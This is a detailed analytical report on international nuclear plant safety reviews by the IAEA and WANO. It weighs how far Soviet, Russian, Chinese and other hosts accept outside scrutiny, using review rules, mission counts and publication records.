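# Nuclear plant safety reviews hosted by Soviet, Russian, Chinese and other non-Western operators

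## Background: who reviews nuclear plants, and what accepting scrutiny would mean

In an international safety review of a nuclear power plant, foreign specialists spend two or three weeks watching how the staff run the plant, then tell the host (the state, operator and plant that invited them) what the staff do well and badly. Two bodies organise the reviews: the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which belongs to governments, and the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which belongs to the organisations that run the plants. The IAEA sent its first team to South Korea in 1983. Operators in the Soviet Union, Russia, China and other states that Western governments saw as rivals or did not trust later received such teams.

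### Operators, regulators, the IAEA and WANO

An operator is the company or state body that runs a plant and employs its control room staff. In much of the West, operators are commercial utilities. Russia's operator belongs to Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation, and China's large operators are also state-owned. Operators write procedures, train shift crews and maintain pumps and valves, and a safety review examines this daily work.

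A national regulator is the government authority that licenses a plant, inspects it and can order it to shut down. The IAEA's *Supporting Member States* describes nuclear safety as a national responsibility, with the agency's safety standards available as a basis for national rules. That arrangement depends on a reasonably strong regulator. According to *Cooperation in Nuclear Power*, an overview by the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, national regulators in the Soviet period lacked the information and independence they needed, and the laws behind them were inadequate. A foreign team might be the first outsiders to examine such a plant's practices closely.

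The IAEA, founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, is an intergovernmental organisation within the United Nations system. In December 2025 it had 181 member states, 35 of which sat on its board, according to CNN's *Nuclear Power/IAEA Fast Facts*. Its safety department offers 19 kinds of review, each only at a member state's request. The requesting party pays, sometimes with help from the agency's aid budget, and receives an advisory report, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Safety and Security*. IAEA officials sometimes suggest that a state request a review. The agency has no power to license or supervise a plant; its *Technical Safety Reviews* lists both among the things it does not do.

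The main review of running plants by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the Operational Safety Review Team (OSART) mission. According to the IAEA's *History of OSART missions*, the agency created the programme in 1982, after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States, and held the first mission at South Korea's Kori plant the next year. A team returned to the Kori site in November 2026. World Nuclear News' *IAEA mission sees commitment to safety at Shin Kori 2* (2026) describes a 16-day visit requested by the South Korean government. The team, which included experts from eight countries, including China and the United States, praised a virtual training system and a network that warns of external hazards. It also told the plant to improve its industrial safety arrangements and contamination control.

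Nuclear operators have reason to care how others run their reactors. Fallout can cross borders, as it did from Chernobyl in 1986. After a meltdown abroad, governments also ask whether their own plants are safe, and even operators with clean records have to answer. Six days after the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) sent out a notice to which every other nuclear plant in the world replied in detail within two months, the World Nuclear Association reports. That October, WANO's members agreed to more frequent reviews and a wider remit, which meant nearly tripling its staff. These shared risks give operators a motive to accept advice from rivals, but also to keep bad news within the industry, because one plant's published faults can frighten people who live near another.

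WANO grew out of that situation. It held its inaugural meeting in Moscow on 15 May 1989 and now has more than 125 members, who run more than 460 reactors. One of its first projects, which took two years, sent staff from every Soviet plant to plants in the West and Western staff to every Soviet plant. WANO carried out its first peer review in 1992, at Paks in Hungary. In these reviews, staff from other operators examine a plant, and the members keep the results to themselves. The model was the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American utilities' body whose ratings of plants affect their insurance premiums. WANO works across many legal systems and has weaker sanctions than the institute. Its membership still spans the political divide. World Nuclear News' *WANO stresses importance of collaboration for nuclear growth* (2026) reports that people from 38 countries attended WANO's September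 2026 meeting in Tokyo, and that China National Nuclear Corporation will host the next one in Shanghai in 2028.

### Safety reviews are not safeguards inspections

News stories about "IAEA inspectors" are usually about safeguards rather than safety reviews. Safeguards are the checks the agency uses to verify that a state has not diverted nuclear material to weapons. Inspectors compare the material at a site with the state's records, and between visits they rely on IAEA seals and cameras. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 such checks in the field, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations.

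Safety reviews assess how well a plant is run, while safeguards inspections check whether nuclear material is being diverted to weapons. A plant can account for all its uranium and still train its operators badly, and a country with a well-run plant can also have a secret enrichment programme.

They also differ in law. Safeguards rest on binding agreements, and the IAEA's *Safeguards legal framework* lists three types. States that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons accept comprehensive safeguards. The treaty's five nuclear-weapon states, including Russia and China, have voluntary-offer agreements, which cover civilian material and sites, according to the Arms Control Association. India, Pakistan and Israel, which are outside the treaty, have placed specific civil facilities under safeguards.

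A legal duty to admit inspectors does not guarantee them access. According to the UK government's *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran* (2026), a June statement to the IAEA's board, Iran was still keeping inspectors out of every site except the Bushehr power plant. The agency therefore could not reach a conclusion for 2025 about previously declared material it had been unable to verify, including 440 kg of high-enriched uranium.

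States have no equivalent duty to admit safety review teams. The closest is the Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force since 1996, under which states report on their own safety arrangements and other members review the reports. The World Nuclear Association calls it an incentive instrument, which works through common interest rather than control and sanction. A state can comply fully without ever letting a foreign reviewer into a plant. Safety reviews are therefore interesting as evidence about rivals, because a host that admits reviewers could have refused them.

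### The Soviet reactor types

Much of the early record concerns Soviet-designed plants, and Western worry about them had a physical basis. *Soviet-Designed Nuclear Power Plant Profiles Introduction*, a 1998 summary by the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), counted 59 reactors of two basic designs, 45 VVERs and 14 RBMKs. The VVER (WWER in IAEA documents) is a pressurised-water reactor, the most common type in the West too. Water under high pressure carries heat from the fuel to steam generators, and the main danger is that a pipe breaks and the water escapes. Western plants have emergency pumps and tanks to refill the core, and a containment, a strong sealed building that holds in radioactive steam.

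The VVER-440/230, the first commercial generation, had neither in the Western sense. The rooms around the reactor could cope with a break in a single four-inch pipe. After a larger break, nine big valves would vent the steam directly into the atmosphere, according to PNNL's *VVER-440 Model 230*. Impurities in the reactor vessel's steel made it turn brittle faster under radiation, and a brittle vessel can crack when cold emergency water reaches it. But the six cooling loops held so much water that in some respects the design was more forgiving than Western plants. The IAEA's *Performance Analysis of WWER-440/230 Nuclear Power Plants* (1997) objected that the safety debate had overlooked the apparently excellent reliability of some Soviet designs. Both judgements can be right, because years of steady output are little evidence of how a plant would survive a rare large break.

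In the VVER-440/213, Soviet designers added emergency cooling and a "bubbler condenser", a tower in which escaping steam passes through water and condenses, but the design still had weak points. *Programs to Improve Nuclear Power Safety Around the World*, a survey from the mid-1990s, explains that the backup pumps feeding the steam generators all stood in the turbine hall, where one fire or flood could disable them all. Argonne National Laboratory lists units of this type at Paks, at Dukovany in the Czech Republic, at Bohunice in Slovakia and at Loviisa in Finland. The two Finnish units have Western instruments and a containment.

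The VVER-1000 is larger and newer and has a full concrete containment. Its faults lie mostly in wiring, fire protection and procedures. Its control and safety circuits are interconnected, so a failed control system might stop a safety system from working, according to PNNL's *The VVER-1000*. Cracks also appeared in 24 steam generators between 1986 and 1991, and in late 1992 staff at the Zaporozhye plant in Ukraine found that eight control rod assemblies had not dropped fully into the core.

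In the RBMK, the type that exploded at Chernobyl, graphite slows the neutrons that keep the reaction going, while the cooling water mostly absorbs them. So the power can rise when the water boils away, whereas in a VVER it would fall. In the original design, inserting the control rods could also raise the power briefly before lowering it. Soviet engineers changed the rods after 1986 and added 24 fast-acting ones. The RBMK still had no modern containment, and the oldest units had no dedicated emergency cooling system.

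Reviews of operating practice can address only some of these problems. According to *Programs to Improve Nuclear Power Safety Around the World*, most Soviet-designed plants had produced electricity at the expense of safety, with poor procedures and maintenance. Visiting experts can help a host correct such habits within a year or two, but their advice cannot add a containment structure to a reactor that lacks one. A host may follow all their advice on training and still run a reactor that its neighbours want closed.

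### Five tests of accepting scrutiny

The same survey credits the Soviet and East European governments with "full cooperation" in the IAEA's reviews. Those words could cover anything from a signed letter of invitation to a rebuilt safety system. Whether rival states accept outside scrutiny of their safety practice is easier to judge in five parts:

1. The host invites reviewers.
2. The host gives up the choice of plant and scope, so that outsiders can look at the worst unit as well as the best.
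3. The host shows reviewers real work, such as a night shift or a repair in progress, and not only briefing rooms and freshly painted corridors.
4. The host publishes the result, meaning the report with its criticisms and not a press release about it.
5. The host acts on unwelcome findings, including the expensive ones, and somebody outside can confirm it.

Inviting reviewers meets the first test but does not show whether an operator meets the other four. In July 2026 Rosatom announced that a 13-person team from WANO's Moscow Centre had spent two weeks reviewing the *Akademik Lomonosov*, a floating nuclear plant in the Russian Arctic. World Nuclear News' *Peer review of floating nuclear plant 'ranks it on par with Russia's* (2026) carried Rosatom's account that the team observed operations, examined documents and found fewer areas for improvement than in 2022. The plant's director said the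 findings put it level with Russia's top nuclear plants. These claims may be true, but the published account did not give the number of faults or describe any of them, so a reader in Norway or Alaska cannot check whether the plant improved or the reviewers were more lenient.

Hosts also invite reviewers for reasons unrelated to openness. A government may want to calm a neighbour, satisfy a lender or promote its reactor exports, and a favourable review helps with all of these. The IAEA's Department of Nuclear Energy, which runs a separate set of reviews, warns in *Supporting Member States* that its peer reviews do not endorse a country's programme, but hosts are still free to quote the praise.

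The same tests should apply to Western hosts. Every IAEA safety review starts with a request, so French and American hosts have a say over what they offer for review, just as Russian hosts do. A rival state that fails the second test may be doing no worse than everyone else, in which case the problem is with the review system and tells us little about rivals. Outsiders can easily check whether a mission took place or a report is public, but often only the review team knows whether it saw real work.

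Several kinds of evidence bear on the tests, and each has limits. The IAEA's rules establish what a host may withhold, but not what any host did withhold. Counts of missions show who invites reviewers and which plants never appear, but they don't distinguish polite visits from searching ones. The best evidence of what reviewers saw, and of what hosts did after bad news, comes from the records of the first Soviet invitations, from 1986 to 1990, and then the harsh reviews of VVER-440/230 plants up to 1992. What later happened to those reactors differed between countries that wanted to join the European Union and countries that did not, and the comparison helps to separate the effect of advice from the effect of political pressure. The public evidence on WANO is mostly what members choose to release, so a lack of published information proves little either way.

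China invited reviewers while its nuclear industry was new, and the damaged fuel at its Taishan plant in 2021 may show how much of that openness remained when a real problem arose. Lithuania's government doubted the safety of the Ostrovets plant in neighbouring Belarus, so the case tests whether a review can persuade anyone who did not ask for it. India, Pakistan and Iran have all been at odds with the non-proliferation system, and their dealings with safety reviewers bear on whether cooperation on safety can survive disputes over weapons. Any lesson for AI developers depends on this record and on whether an accident at one developer would hurt the others, as Chernobyl hurt the operators who met in Moscow in 1989.

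## Evidence from the rules: what a host of an IAEA review controls

French, American, Russian and Chinese plants all receive OSART missions under the same published procedure. The IAEA's 86-page *OSART Guidelines* (2022) sets out the full rules, and the agency's brochure *Operational Safety Review Team (OSART)* summarises the stages for possible hosts. A mission takes three years or more from the first letter to the last visit, and the host and the review team each make some of the decisions during that time.

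### Before the team arrives

A member state requests a mission by writing to the head of the IAEA's safety department 18 to 24 months before its preferred date, and the letter names a specific plant. The host therefore chooses the plant, which is half of the second test, before the agency is involved. The host also has some say over timing, but teams do not usually visit a plant in its first year of operation, and for a plant that has not yet started up, the agency prefers to come three to six months before the first fuel is loaded.

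About a year before the mission, the two IAEA officials who will lead it spend around three days at the plant. They and the managers agree on the exact scope, the preparations, how to report the results and any media involvement. The IAEA lists 15 areas that a team can review. Eleven are standard at a running plant, including training, control room operations, maintenance, radiation protection and emergency preparedness. Others depend on the plant's plans. For example, a team may review ageing equipment if the operator wants to extend a reactor's life. A detailed study of safety culture, meaning staff's shared attitudes and assumptions about safety, is optional.

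In a guide for hosts, the IAEA calls the OSART flexible and says it can tailor the review areas to the plant's request. A team leader can argue for including an awkward area, but the published procedure gives the agency no way to impose one. Security, meaning protection against theft and sabotage, is always outside the scope, though a reviewer who notices a security problem can tell the plant manager.

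To prepare, the plant checks itself against the IAEA's safety standards. At least a month before the mission, it sends the team an advance information package describing its organisation, working practices, design and performance figures. The reviewers' first information about the plant therefore comes from its managers. The plant also appoints a counterpart for each review area, often a senior official, and a "host plant peer", an experienced employee who liaises between the staff and the reviewers.

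Such long notice gives a plant time to find and repair faults in the year before the visit, which makes it safer, and the IAEA counts this self-examination among the purposes of the programme. But it also gives managers time to rehearse answers, so the team may learn less about how the plant normally runs.

The IAEA recruits the team. Besides the two officials, the team has up to 16 outside reviewers, most of them from plants in other countries, and up to three observers from plants that expect to host a mission themselves. The guide for hosts requires reviewers to have at least ten years' experience in the nuclear field, including five as supervisors. The agency changes the experts for every mission and excludes anyone of the host country's nationality, so a Russian engineer may review a plant in Spain but not one in Russia. Reviewers work in English, and at many plants they must rely on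 translated documents and on their counterparts to explain the translations.

### Three weeks at the plant

The team spends the first days on access formalities, training, a meeting with senior managers and the national regulator, and a tour. For the tour, it splits into groups and tries to cover as much of the plant as possible, looking for places to revisit. From then until the end of the second week, each reviewer examines one area by reading documents, interviewing staff and watching people work.

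The IAEA says that reviewers generally spend more than half of these two weeks in the field. They watch whether workers follow written procedures, how supervisors check them and what state the equipment is in. Reviewers may also request documents in their own area that were not in the advance package. The team therefore has considerable freedom to decide what to look at within the agreed scope. It is also hard to stage good maintenance for two weeks in front of a dozen or more people who have done the job themselves. The third test, whether the host shows reviewers real work, depends heavily on this period. The written procedure calls for direct observation, but it cannot establish whether a particular shift supervisor postponed a difficult repair until the visitors had left.

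Plant staff are present throughout the review. Counterparts check that a reviewer's notes are correct and that a practice the reviewer saw is typical of the plant. The host plant peer attends the team's own meetings, where members compare the day's facts and work towards a common view. The team leader briefs the plant manager every day. The host therefore hears of a criticism while the team is still forming it and can produce a missing document or an explanation.

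This closeness helps foreign engineers, who can easily misread an unfamiliar plant, but it also gives managers repeated chances to persuade them to soften a finding. Under the rules, the team decides, and its members must reach consensus on every finding in the last days of the mission. They sort their findings into recommendations, suggestions and good practices, and tie each recommendation and suggestion to a requirement in an IAEA safety standard. A plant manager who disputes a recommendation must therefore challenge a standard shared by the IAEA's member states, rather than one foreigner's preference.

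According to the IAEA, an OSART mission is neither a regulatory inspection nor an audit against national rules. In World Nuclear News' *IAEA highlights effectiveness of peer safety reviews*, the agency explained that reviewers also do not try to rate a plant's overall safety. A neighbouring government therefore cannot expect a team to declare a reactor too dangerous to run.

### The report and the 90-day rule

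Before they leave, the reviewers write up their observations as technical notes. The team leader hands these to the plant manager at the exit meeting, where each reviewer presents the findings in one area. The notes are restricted documents, and the IAEA treats them as the experts' field notes. There is a press conference on the day of the exit meeting only if the plant organises one. The IAEA sometimes issues a press release, at the plant's request.

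The team leader next turns the notes into an official IAEA report, which lists every recommendation, suggestion and good practice. The published procedure allows the plant and the national regulator to comment on the draft but mentions no right to delete anything from it.

According to the IAEA's *What happens after an OSART mission?*, the agency sends the final report to the state that requested the mission, and at first only the IAEA, the utility and the regulator may have it. The IAEA lifts this restriction after 90 days, a step known as derestriction, unless the host country requests otherwise.

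The report thus becomes public after three months unless the government asks to keep it confidential, which it can do without giving a public reason. The plant separately decides whether to ask for a press release, so the public may read a positive one in the week the team leaves and never see the report's criticisms. Many hosts do post their reports online, and the agency publishes the main conclusions of derestricted reports on its website.

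A host that objects to the release of its report can also deprive plants with similar equipment of the lessons. The IAEA keeps a database of mission results going back to 1991 and shares it with people in the industry on request, but it adds a mission's findings only after the report is derestricted.

About 18 months after the mission, three to five reviewers return for a week. Before they arrive, the host writes an account of what it did about each finding. The reviewers check this account by interviewing staff, reading documents and going into the plant, then give each finding one of three grades. "Issue resolved" means the plant has dealt with the root cause, not just the examples the team saw. "Satisfactory progress" means the actions taken give high confidence of a solution in a reasonable time, and "insufficient progress" means they do not.

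The IAEA reports that in 93 follow-up visits between 2001 and 2018, more than 97% of findings had reached one of the top two grades. This is good evidence that hosts who accept a return visit do, or at least start, most of what the team asked. But the figure combines finished work with promised work and leaves out hosts that did not have the reviewers back. It also gives a corrected form the same weight as a rebuilt fire barrier. The IAEA does not penalize plants that earn the lowest grade.

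### The argument over compulsory inspection

IAEA experts had never inspected the reactor that exploded at Chernobyl, and after the accident some member states concluded that inspection should no longer depend on an invitation. *Nuclear Power Safety* (1988), a report by the US General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, describes the dispute. Austria, Finland and West Germany proposed mandatory safety standards, with inspectors to verify compliance. They argued that this would reduce the risk of accidents and make governments more open about their safety rules. Austria and West Germany suggested two possible models, the IAEA's safeguards and the OSART programme itself.

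In November 1986 the agency brought together more than 170 experts from 48 countries to consider the idea. They recommended more OSART missions but judged mandatory international rules unnecessary. The United States was among the countries that opposed mandatory rules. Its ambassador to the IAEA called safety standards and inspections "jealously guarded national prerogatives" in most countries. American officials also feared that states negotiating a binding standard would settle on the weakest one everybody could accept.

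Cost was also an issue. Safeguards cost the IAEA $38 million in 1986, and the State Department expected safety inspections to cost more because the agency would need specialists in every type of reactor. IAEA officials replied that the inspections would cost a small fraction of what it took to build and run the world's 396 power reactors, and might make the reactors safer.

Member states also floated three ideas that stopped short of a full inspection system:

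- States would accept an OSART mission whenever the IAEA asked for one, and the agency would ask for a certain number each year.
- States would promise to invite missions at a certain frequency.
- IAEA staff would tell the agency's board of governors when a host ignored a team's advice.

The first would have stopped the host from choosing the plant. The second would have let the host keep choosing but made refusal visible, and a state with few plants would soon have run out of good ones to offer. The third would have backed the fifth test with some pressure. Nearly four decades later, a mission still begins with a letter that the state sends voluntarily.

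The rules of the 1980s restricted publication more than today's do. The GAO found that a mission's results went to the host government for its exclusive use, and the reform proposals would have kept reports confidential unless a member wished otherwise. A government that once had to act to release a report now has to act to stop its release. This is the largest formal change in what a host controls, but it did not require governments to admit reviewers.

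In this dispute, the United States defended the principle of invitation and insisted on keeping the freedom to choose which of its plants to offer for review. Soviet and Chinese ministries later used the same freedom, which is relevant to judging these rival states.

The GAO's *Nuclear Power Safety* (1991) reported that a host could offer its "best" reactor or none at all, so nobody could be sure a team would see the reactors with serious problems. No OSART team had yet visited any of the Soviet Union's 16 operating RBMKs, the type of reactor at Chernobyl. There had been only 11 return visits after 34 missions to operating plants. The GAO recommended that the State Department reconsider its opposition to binding standards and press for the IAEA to have more say in choosing reactors.

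### The Convention on Nuclear Safety

Article 5 of the *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) requires each party to report, before every review meeting, on what it has done to meet its obligations. Those obligations are general, such as having an independent regulator. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (1999) pointed out that the convention does not require any country to close an unsafe reactor.

The review works through an exchange of documents. Under the IAEA's *Guidelines regarding the Review Process under the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2023), the parties divide into groups that mix countries with large, small and no nuclear programmes. Each state posts its report on a restricted website seven and a half months before the meeting. Other parties in any group may send written questions, which the state should answer at least a month before the meeting. At the meeting, the group discusses the report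 and agrees a written review that names the country's good practices and the "challenges" it still has to meet.

This process covers matters that an OSART host can avoid. A party has to account for all its civilian nuclear power plants, so it cannot present a new one and leave out an old one. It must also answer questions from governments it would not invite into a control room. Parties describe how they have responded to the findings of international review missions, so an OSART recommendation may come up even if the host has blocked the report's release.

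However, the state writes the report itself, and no one visits to check it. The group adopts its conclusions by consensus, and the country under review is a full member of its own group, so any criticism needs the agreement of the government it concerns. The IAEA posts each national report within 90 days after the meeting unless the state objects, which is much the same rule as for OSART reports. Only the parties see the group's review of each country, and the published summary of the meeting does not name countries when it describes problems. The GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2010) surveyed the parties and found that they valued the national reports and the peer review, but it also reported some concerns about limited public access.

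The tenth review meeting, held in Vienna in April 2026, gives an idea of how seriously states take these duties. The Convention on Nuclear Safety had 81 parties in June 2017, according to World Nuclear News' *Greater transparency for nuclear safety convention*, and 98 by the meeting. According to the contracting parties' *Summary Report* (2026), 87 of them attended, including Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Belarus. Iran, which operates the Bushehr plant, is not a party. States put 5,481 written questions to one another and left only 79 unanswered.

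Thirteen parties did not submit the legally required report, and China was among 11 that submitted theirs late. The 13 were mostly states without nuclear power, such as Mali and Cambodia, so the missing reports are weak evidence about plant operators. At the time of the meeting, the IAEA's website carried 12 of the national reports, including those of Belarus and France but not those of Russia, China or the United States. Some parties had posted their reports on their own national websites.

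The summary does not name even the party that could only partly meet its obligations because it had lost control of a nuclear installation in an armed conflict. Readers can identify it as Ukraine only from a footnote about other parties' disagreement over "ZNPP", the Zaporozhye plant, which Russian forces hold.

### The case for host control and the case against it

Defenders of host control point out that reviewers need help from the plant's staff. A foreign engineer with three weeks at an unfamiliar plant will find far more if the maintenance staff point out what worries them, and the staff are less likely to do so if they expect to read about it in a newspaper. In its 1988 report, the GAO described the same concern about compulsory inspections. Circulating the results more widely could make relations between states and the agency confrontational, and inspectors might get less access. In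 1991 the GAO found that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published reports of incidents at American plants but kept foreign reports confidential because it feared other countries would stop sending them.

The argument strongly supports protecting rough notes and private conversations, which the OSART rules already do by restricting the technical notes. It is a weaker reason to withhold the final report, because by then the team has checked its facts with the plant, the host has commented on the draft, and the text deals with practices at the plant. A state may still fear embarrassment, and an agency that depends on invitations has to take that fear into account. But the report is published unless the host objects, so a host that objects has chosen to keep the findings private.

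Candour does not explain why the host should choose the plant, either, since staff at an old reactor could speak as freely as staff at a new one. The reason for letting the host choose is that some governments would otherwise refuse to take part. It is impossible to know whether they would have refused, because the member states never adopted the stronger proposals. Making reviews compulsory would not have guaranteed openness. A former chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission told the GAO that the IAEA kept its safeguards inspection reports secret even from other member states.

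The choice of reactors matters more because reviews are scarce. Around 1990, OSART teams reviewed six or seven of the 412 operating reactors a year. At that pace, reviewing each one once would have taken about 60 years. If the IAEA had been free to choose, it still would have left most reactors unreviewed, but it could have started with the ones that worried it most.

Under these rules, an OSART team cannot visit a plant that the state has not named, examine an area outside the agreed scope, or publish its report over the state's objection. Within these limits, a government may offer its oldest reactor, request every standard review area and let the report become public after 90 days, or it may offer its newest reactor, bargain over the scope and object to publication before the 90 days end. Both approaches follow the procedure, so distinguishing between such hosts requires a record of which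 plants each state has offered and which reports it has allowed to be published.

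## Evidence from counting missions: who invites reviewers, to which plants, and what is published

The IAEA keeps a table of missions by country and an online calendar of individual visits. The table, published in an IAEA brochure, shows that the agency had carried out 210 OSART missions at 118 plants in 37 states by December 2020, along with 151 follow-up visits. By May 2022 the totals had risen to 213 missions, 119 plants and 156 follow-up visits, still in 37 states.

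Later missions include those to Novovoronezh in Russia in January 2025 and San'ao in China that June, both listed in the IAEA's *Peer Review and Advisory Services Calendar*. The worldwide total had therefore reached at least 215 by the end of June 2025.

| Host | Missions to December 2020 | Follow-up visits to December 2020 | Later total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 11 | 9 | at least 13 (2025) |
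| China | 13 | 10 | at least 14 (2025) |
| Ukraine | 14 | 9 | 14 (2022) |
| Pakistan | 6 | 2 | 6 (2022) |
| Bulgaria | 7 | 5 | 7 (2022) |
| India | 1 | 1 | 1 (2022) |
| Iran | 1 | 0 | 1 (2022) |
| Belarus | 1 | 0 | 1 (2022) |
| France | 31 | 26 | 34 (2022) |
| United States | 9 | 7 | 9 (2022) |

### What the totals include

The IAEA lists Soviet missions under the countries that inherited the plants. Ukraine's list starts with a mission in 1988, three years before independence, and Russia's includes one in 1989 and two in 1991. The Soviet government invited all four teams. After the Soviet Union broke up, Russia hosted reviewers in 1993 and then not again until 2005, when a mission went to the Volgodonsk plant. Ukraine hosted at least six missions between 1994 and 1996.

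Besides ordinary and pre-OSART missions, the IAEA counts technical exchanges, expert missions to Soviet-type reactors, and safety reviews that covered reactor design in its totals. Ukraine and Bulgaria both hosted some of these other visits, so not all of Ukraine's 14 missions were standard three-week reviews.

Some totals do not match the years listed beside them. Russia has 11 missions but 12 years. The extra year may be 2019, when reviewers made a follow-up visit to the Leningrad plant (World Nuclear News, *IAEA notes improved safety at Leningrad plant*, 2019). The United States has nine missions and ten years, while Ukraine has 14 missions and 13 years. The table lists 1996 once for Ukraine, but the IAEA calendar shows two missions there that year, to the Khmelnitskiy and South Ukraine plants. Pakistan's total stayed at six in the 2022 edition, although the year listed for its latest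 mission changed from 2015 to 2020. The country totals for 2020 add up to 207, three short of the published 210. Errors of this size could reverse a comparison between Russia and China, though not one between France and India.

### Missions per reactor

Countries with more reactors have more opportunities to invite a team, so dividing missions by operating reactors gives a fairer comparison. At the end of 2020 the United States had 94 reactors, France 56, China 50, Russia 38, India 22 and Pakistan 5. Published reactor counts vary by one or two because sources treat idle units differently. Russia's 11 missions and 38 reactors give 0.29 missions per reactor.

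| Host | Missions | Reactors | Missions per reactor | Rank by missions | Rank per reactor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | 6 | 5 | 1.20 | 5 | 1 |
| France | 31 | 56 | 0.55 | 1 | 2 |
| Russia | 11 | 38 | 0.29 | 3 | 3 |
| China | 13 | 50 | 0.26 | 2 | 4 |
| United States | 9 | 94 | 0.10 | 4 | 5 |
| India | 1 | 22 | 0.05 | 6 | 6 |

Pakistan moves from fifth to first when countries are ranked by missions per reactor. It would still lead if two of its six missions were excluded as technical exchanges, because four missions to five reactors is a rate of 0.80. Russia and China are too close to rank, since leaving out the three Soviet missions lowers Russia's rate to 0.21, below China's.

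The comparison with the United States is more robust. Russia and China have each hosted nearly three times as many missions per reactor as the United States, which operates more reactors than any other Western country and argued in the 1980s for keeping reviews voluntary. Both countries therefore did better than the United States on the first of the five tests, whether a host invites reviewers.

However, outsiders may still review the plants of a country with a low mission rate. American operators review one another through their own institute. In India, WANO had organised peer reviews of all 20 reactors before the first OSART team arrived in 2012, according to Business Standard's *IAEA to complete operational safety review of Rajasthan nuclear plants on Wednesday* (2012). India had therefore accepted foreign reviewers for years, but the results stayed among operators.

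The calculation also divides nearly four decades of missions by the number of reactors in a single year, which hides a change in China. China hosted nine missions up to the end of 2005, when it had nine reactors. Over the next 15 years it added 41 reactors and hosted four missions. Chinese operators needed less basic advice by then, and the IAEA could not have kept pace with so much construction. But China's total of 13 mostly reflects the practice of a small, new industry, so it is weak evidence of how readily Chinese operators accept review today.

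### What the public can download

The IAEA calendar lists the date of each visit and, for some visits, a file to download. The count below uses a sample of first visits to estimate how much hosts let the public read. It treats a report as available if the IAEA website offers any file about it. The sample covers seven of Russia's missions, three of China's, two of Pakistan's and India's only one, with four French missions for comparison. It leaves out missions to Russia before 2005 and most missions to China and Pakistan.

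| Host | File available | No file | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Balakovo 2008, Kola 2014, Leningrad 2017, Rosenergoatom head office 2018, Kalinin 2021 | Volgodonsk 2005, Novovoronezh 2025 | 5 of 7 |
| China | Tianwan 2004 | Daya Bay 1996, San'ao 2025 | 1 of 3 |
| India | Rajasthan 2012 | none | 1 of 1 |
| Pakistan | Chashma 2004 | Chashma 1996 | 1 of 2 |
| France | Cattenom 1994, Dampierre 1996, Penly 2004, Gravelines 2012 | none | 4 of 4 |

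The two visits in 2025 should probably not count against their hosts. The entries date from August 2025, less than 90 days after the San'ao team left. The final report on Novovoronezh would normally have reached the Russian government around the end of April, and the 90-day limit on readers would have lasted until late July. Excluding these two visits, Russia has five files for six missions and China has one for two.

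Many of the missing files are old, and some belong to Western hosts. The IAEA has no file for its 2004 missions to Kashiwazaki in Japan and Philippsburg in Germany, its 2008 mission to Forsmark in Sweden, or six Ukrainian missions between 1994 and 2004. A missing file is therefore poor evidence that a government objected to publication. The plant may have posted the report on its own website, or the agency may never have added an old document to the calendar. France is unusual in having files from as early as 1994, while Russia's record since 2008 looks much like that of a Western host. The samples for China and Pakistan are too small to judge.

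The files are usually much shorter than the reports. The IAEA file on the 2017 Leningrad mission consists of an executive summary, an introduction and the main conclusions. The team made seven suggestions, and the file describes the three that the team considered most significant. These concerned undemanding performance indicators, uneven use of techniques for preventing human error, and control of radiation doses. The file does not describe the other four suggestions or give the observations behind any of the seven.

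In 2018, an OSART mission reviewed Rosenergoatom, the Rosatom company that runs Russia's nuclear plants. Rosatom's press release about the review, *OSART mission confirms safety commitment at Rosenergoatom*, ends by claiming that "All OSART mission reports are publicly available." The public can indeed read something about most recent Russian missions, but a summary with three of seven suggestions only partly meets the fourth test, which requires the report with its criticisms. The IAEA posts the same kind of summary for other hosts, so this shortfall comes from the agency's practice as much as from Russia's.

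The calendar has even less on what happened afterwards. None of the 26 dated OSART follow-up visits in the sampled entries, from Kola in 1994 to Borssele in the Netherlands in 2025, has a file. Their hosts include France, Spain, Japan and Switzerland as well as Russia, Belarus and Pakistan.

### The selection problem

The government chooses which plants are reviewed, so they are not a random sample of the country's reactors. Suppose a country has five well-run plants and five badly run ones, and a team would make five findings at each well-run plant and 15 at each of the others. The true average is ten findings per plant. If the ministry offers only the well-run plants, every published report will accurately show five findings, and the average will be too low. Inviting more teams to the same five plants would not correct this underestimate.

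The Leningrad mission reviewed only Unit 4, the youngest of the site's four RBMKs, which had started supplying electricity in 1981. Leaving out Unit 1 made sense because it was due to close the following year. Still, nobody could use the mission's seven suggestions to judge the older units.

The review did not cover emergency preparedness, which the IAEA lists among the standard areas for a running plant. According to the IAEA, the 2008 Balakovo mission did not cover it either. Two of the Russian missions with published summaries therefore provide no evidence about how the plant and its neighbours would cope with an accident. Emergency plans may be harder to include because they depend on local authorities as well as the plant.

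Preparation makes a low number of findings harder to interpret. Before the visit, the Leningrad plant compared itself extensively with the IAEA's standards and did what the team called considerable work to close the gaps. The team's seven suggestions may therefore mean that the plant was good, that the staff had just fixed its faults, or that the reviewers were lenient. If the staff had just fixed the faults, that would still be a success for the programme, provided the fixes lasted.

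The range of plants reviewed also suggests that Russia does not show only its best. Rosatom's *Mission Complete*, an account of the 2018 head-office review, lists earlier missions to Leningrad, Balakovo, Rostov (also called Volgodonsk), Smolensk, Kola and Novovoronezh. Kalinin followed in 2021. These plants include old VVERs and RBMKs as well as newer reactors, and the more plants a government opens to review, the less selective it can be. But the list omits Kursk, another RBMK plant, and the smaller Beloyarsk and Bilibino plants.

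In January 2025 Russia offered reviewers two units at Novovoronezh, an early 417-megawatt VVER-440 (Unit 4) and a modern 1,180-megawatt reactor (Unit 6). Plant managers said they had initiated the review themselves, according to Atom Media's *An OSART Mission Begins at Novovoronezh NPP to Assess Operational Safety*. Including the older reactor makes the invitation more convincing than offering Unit 6 alone would have.

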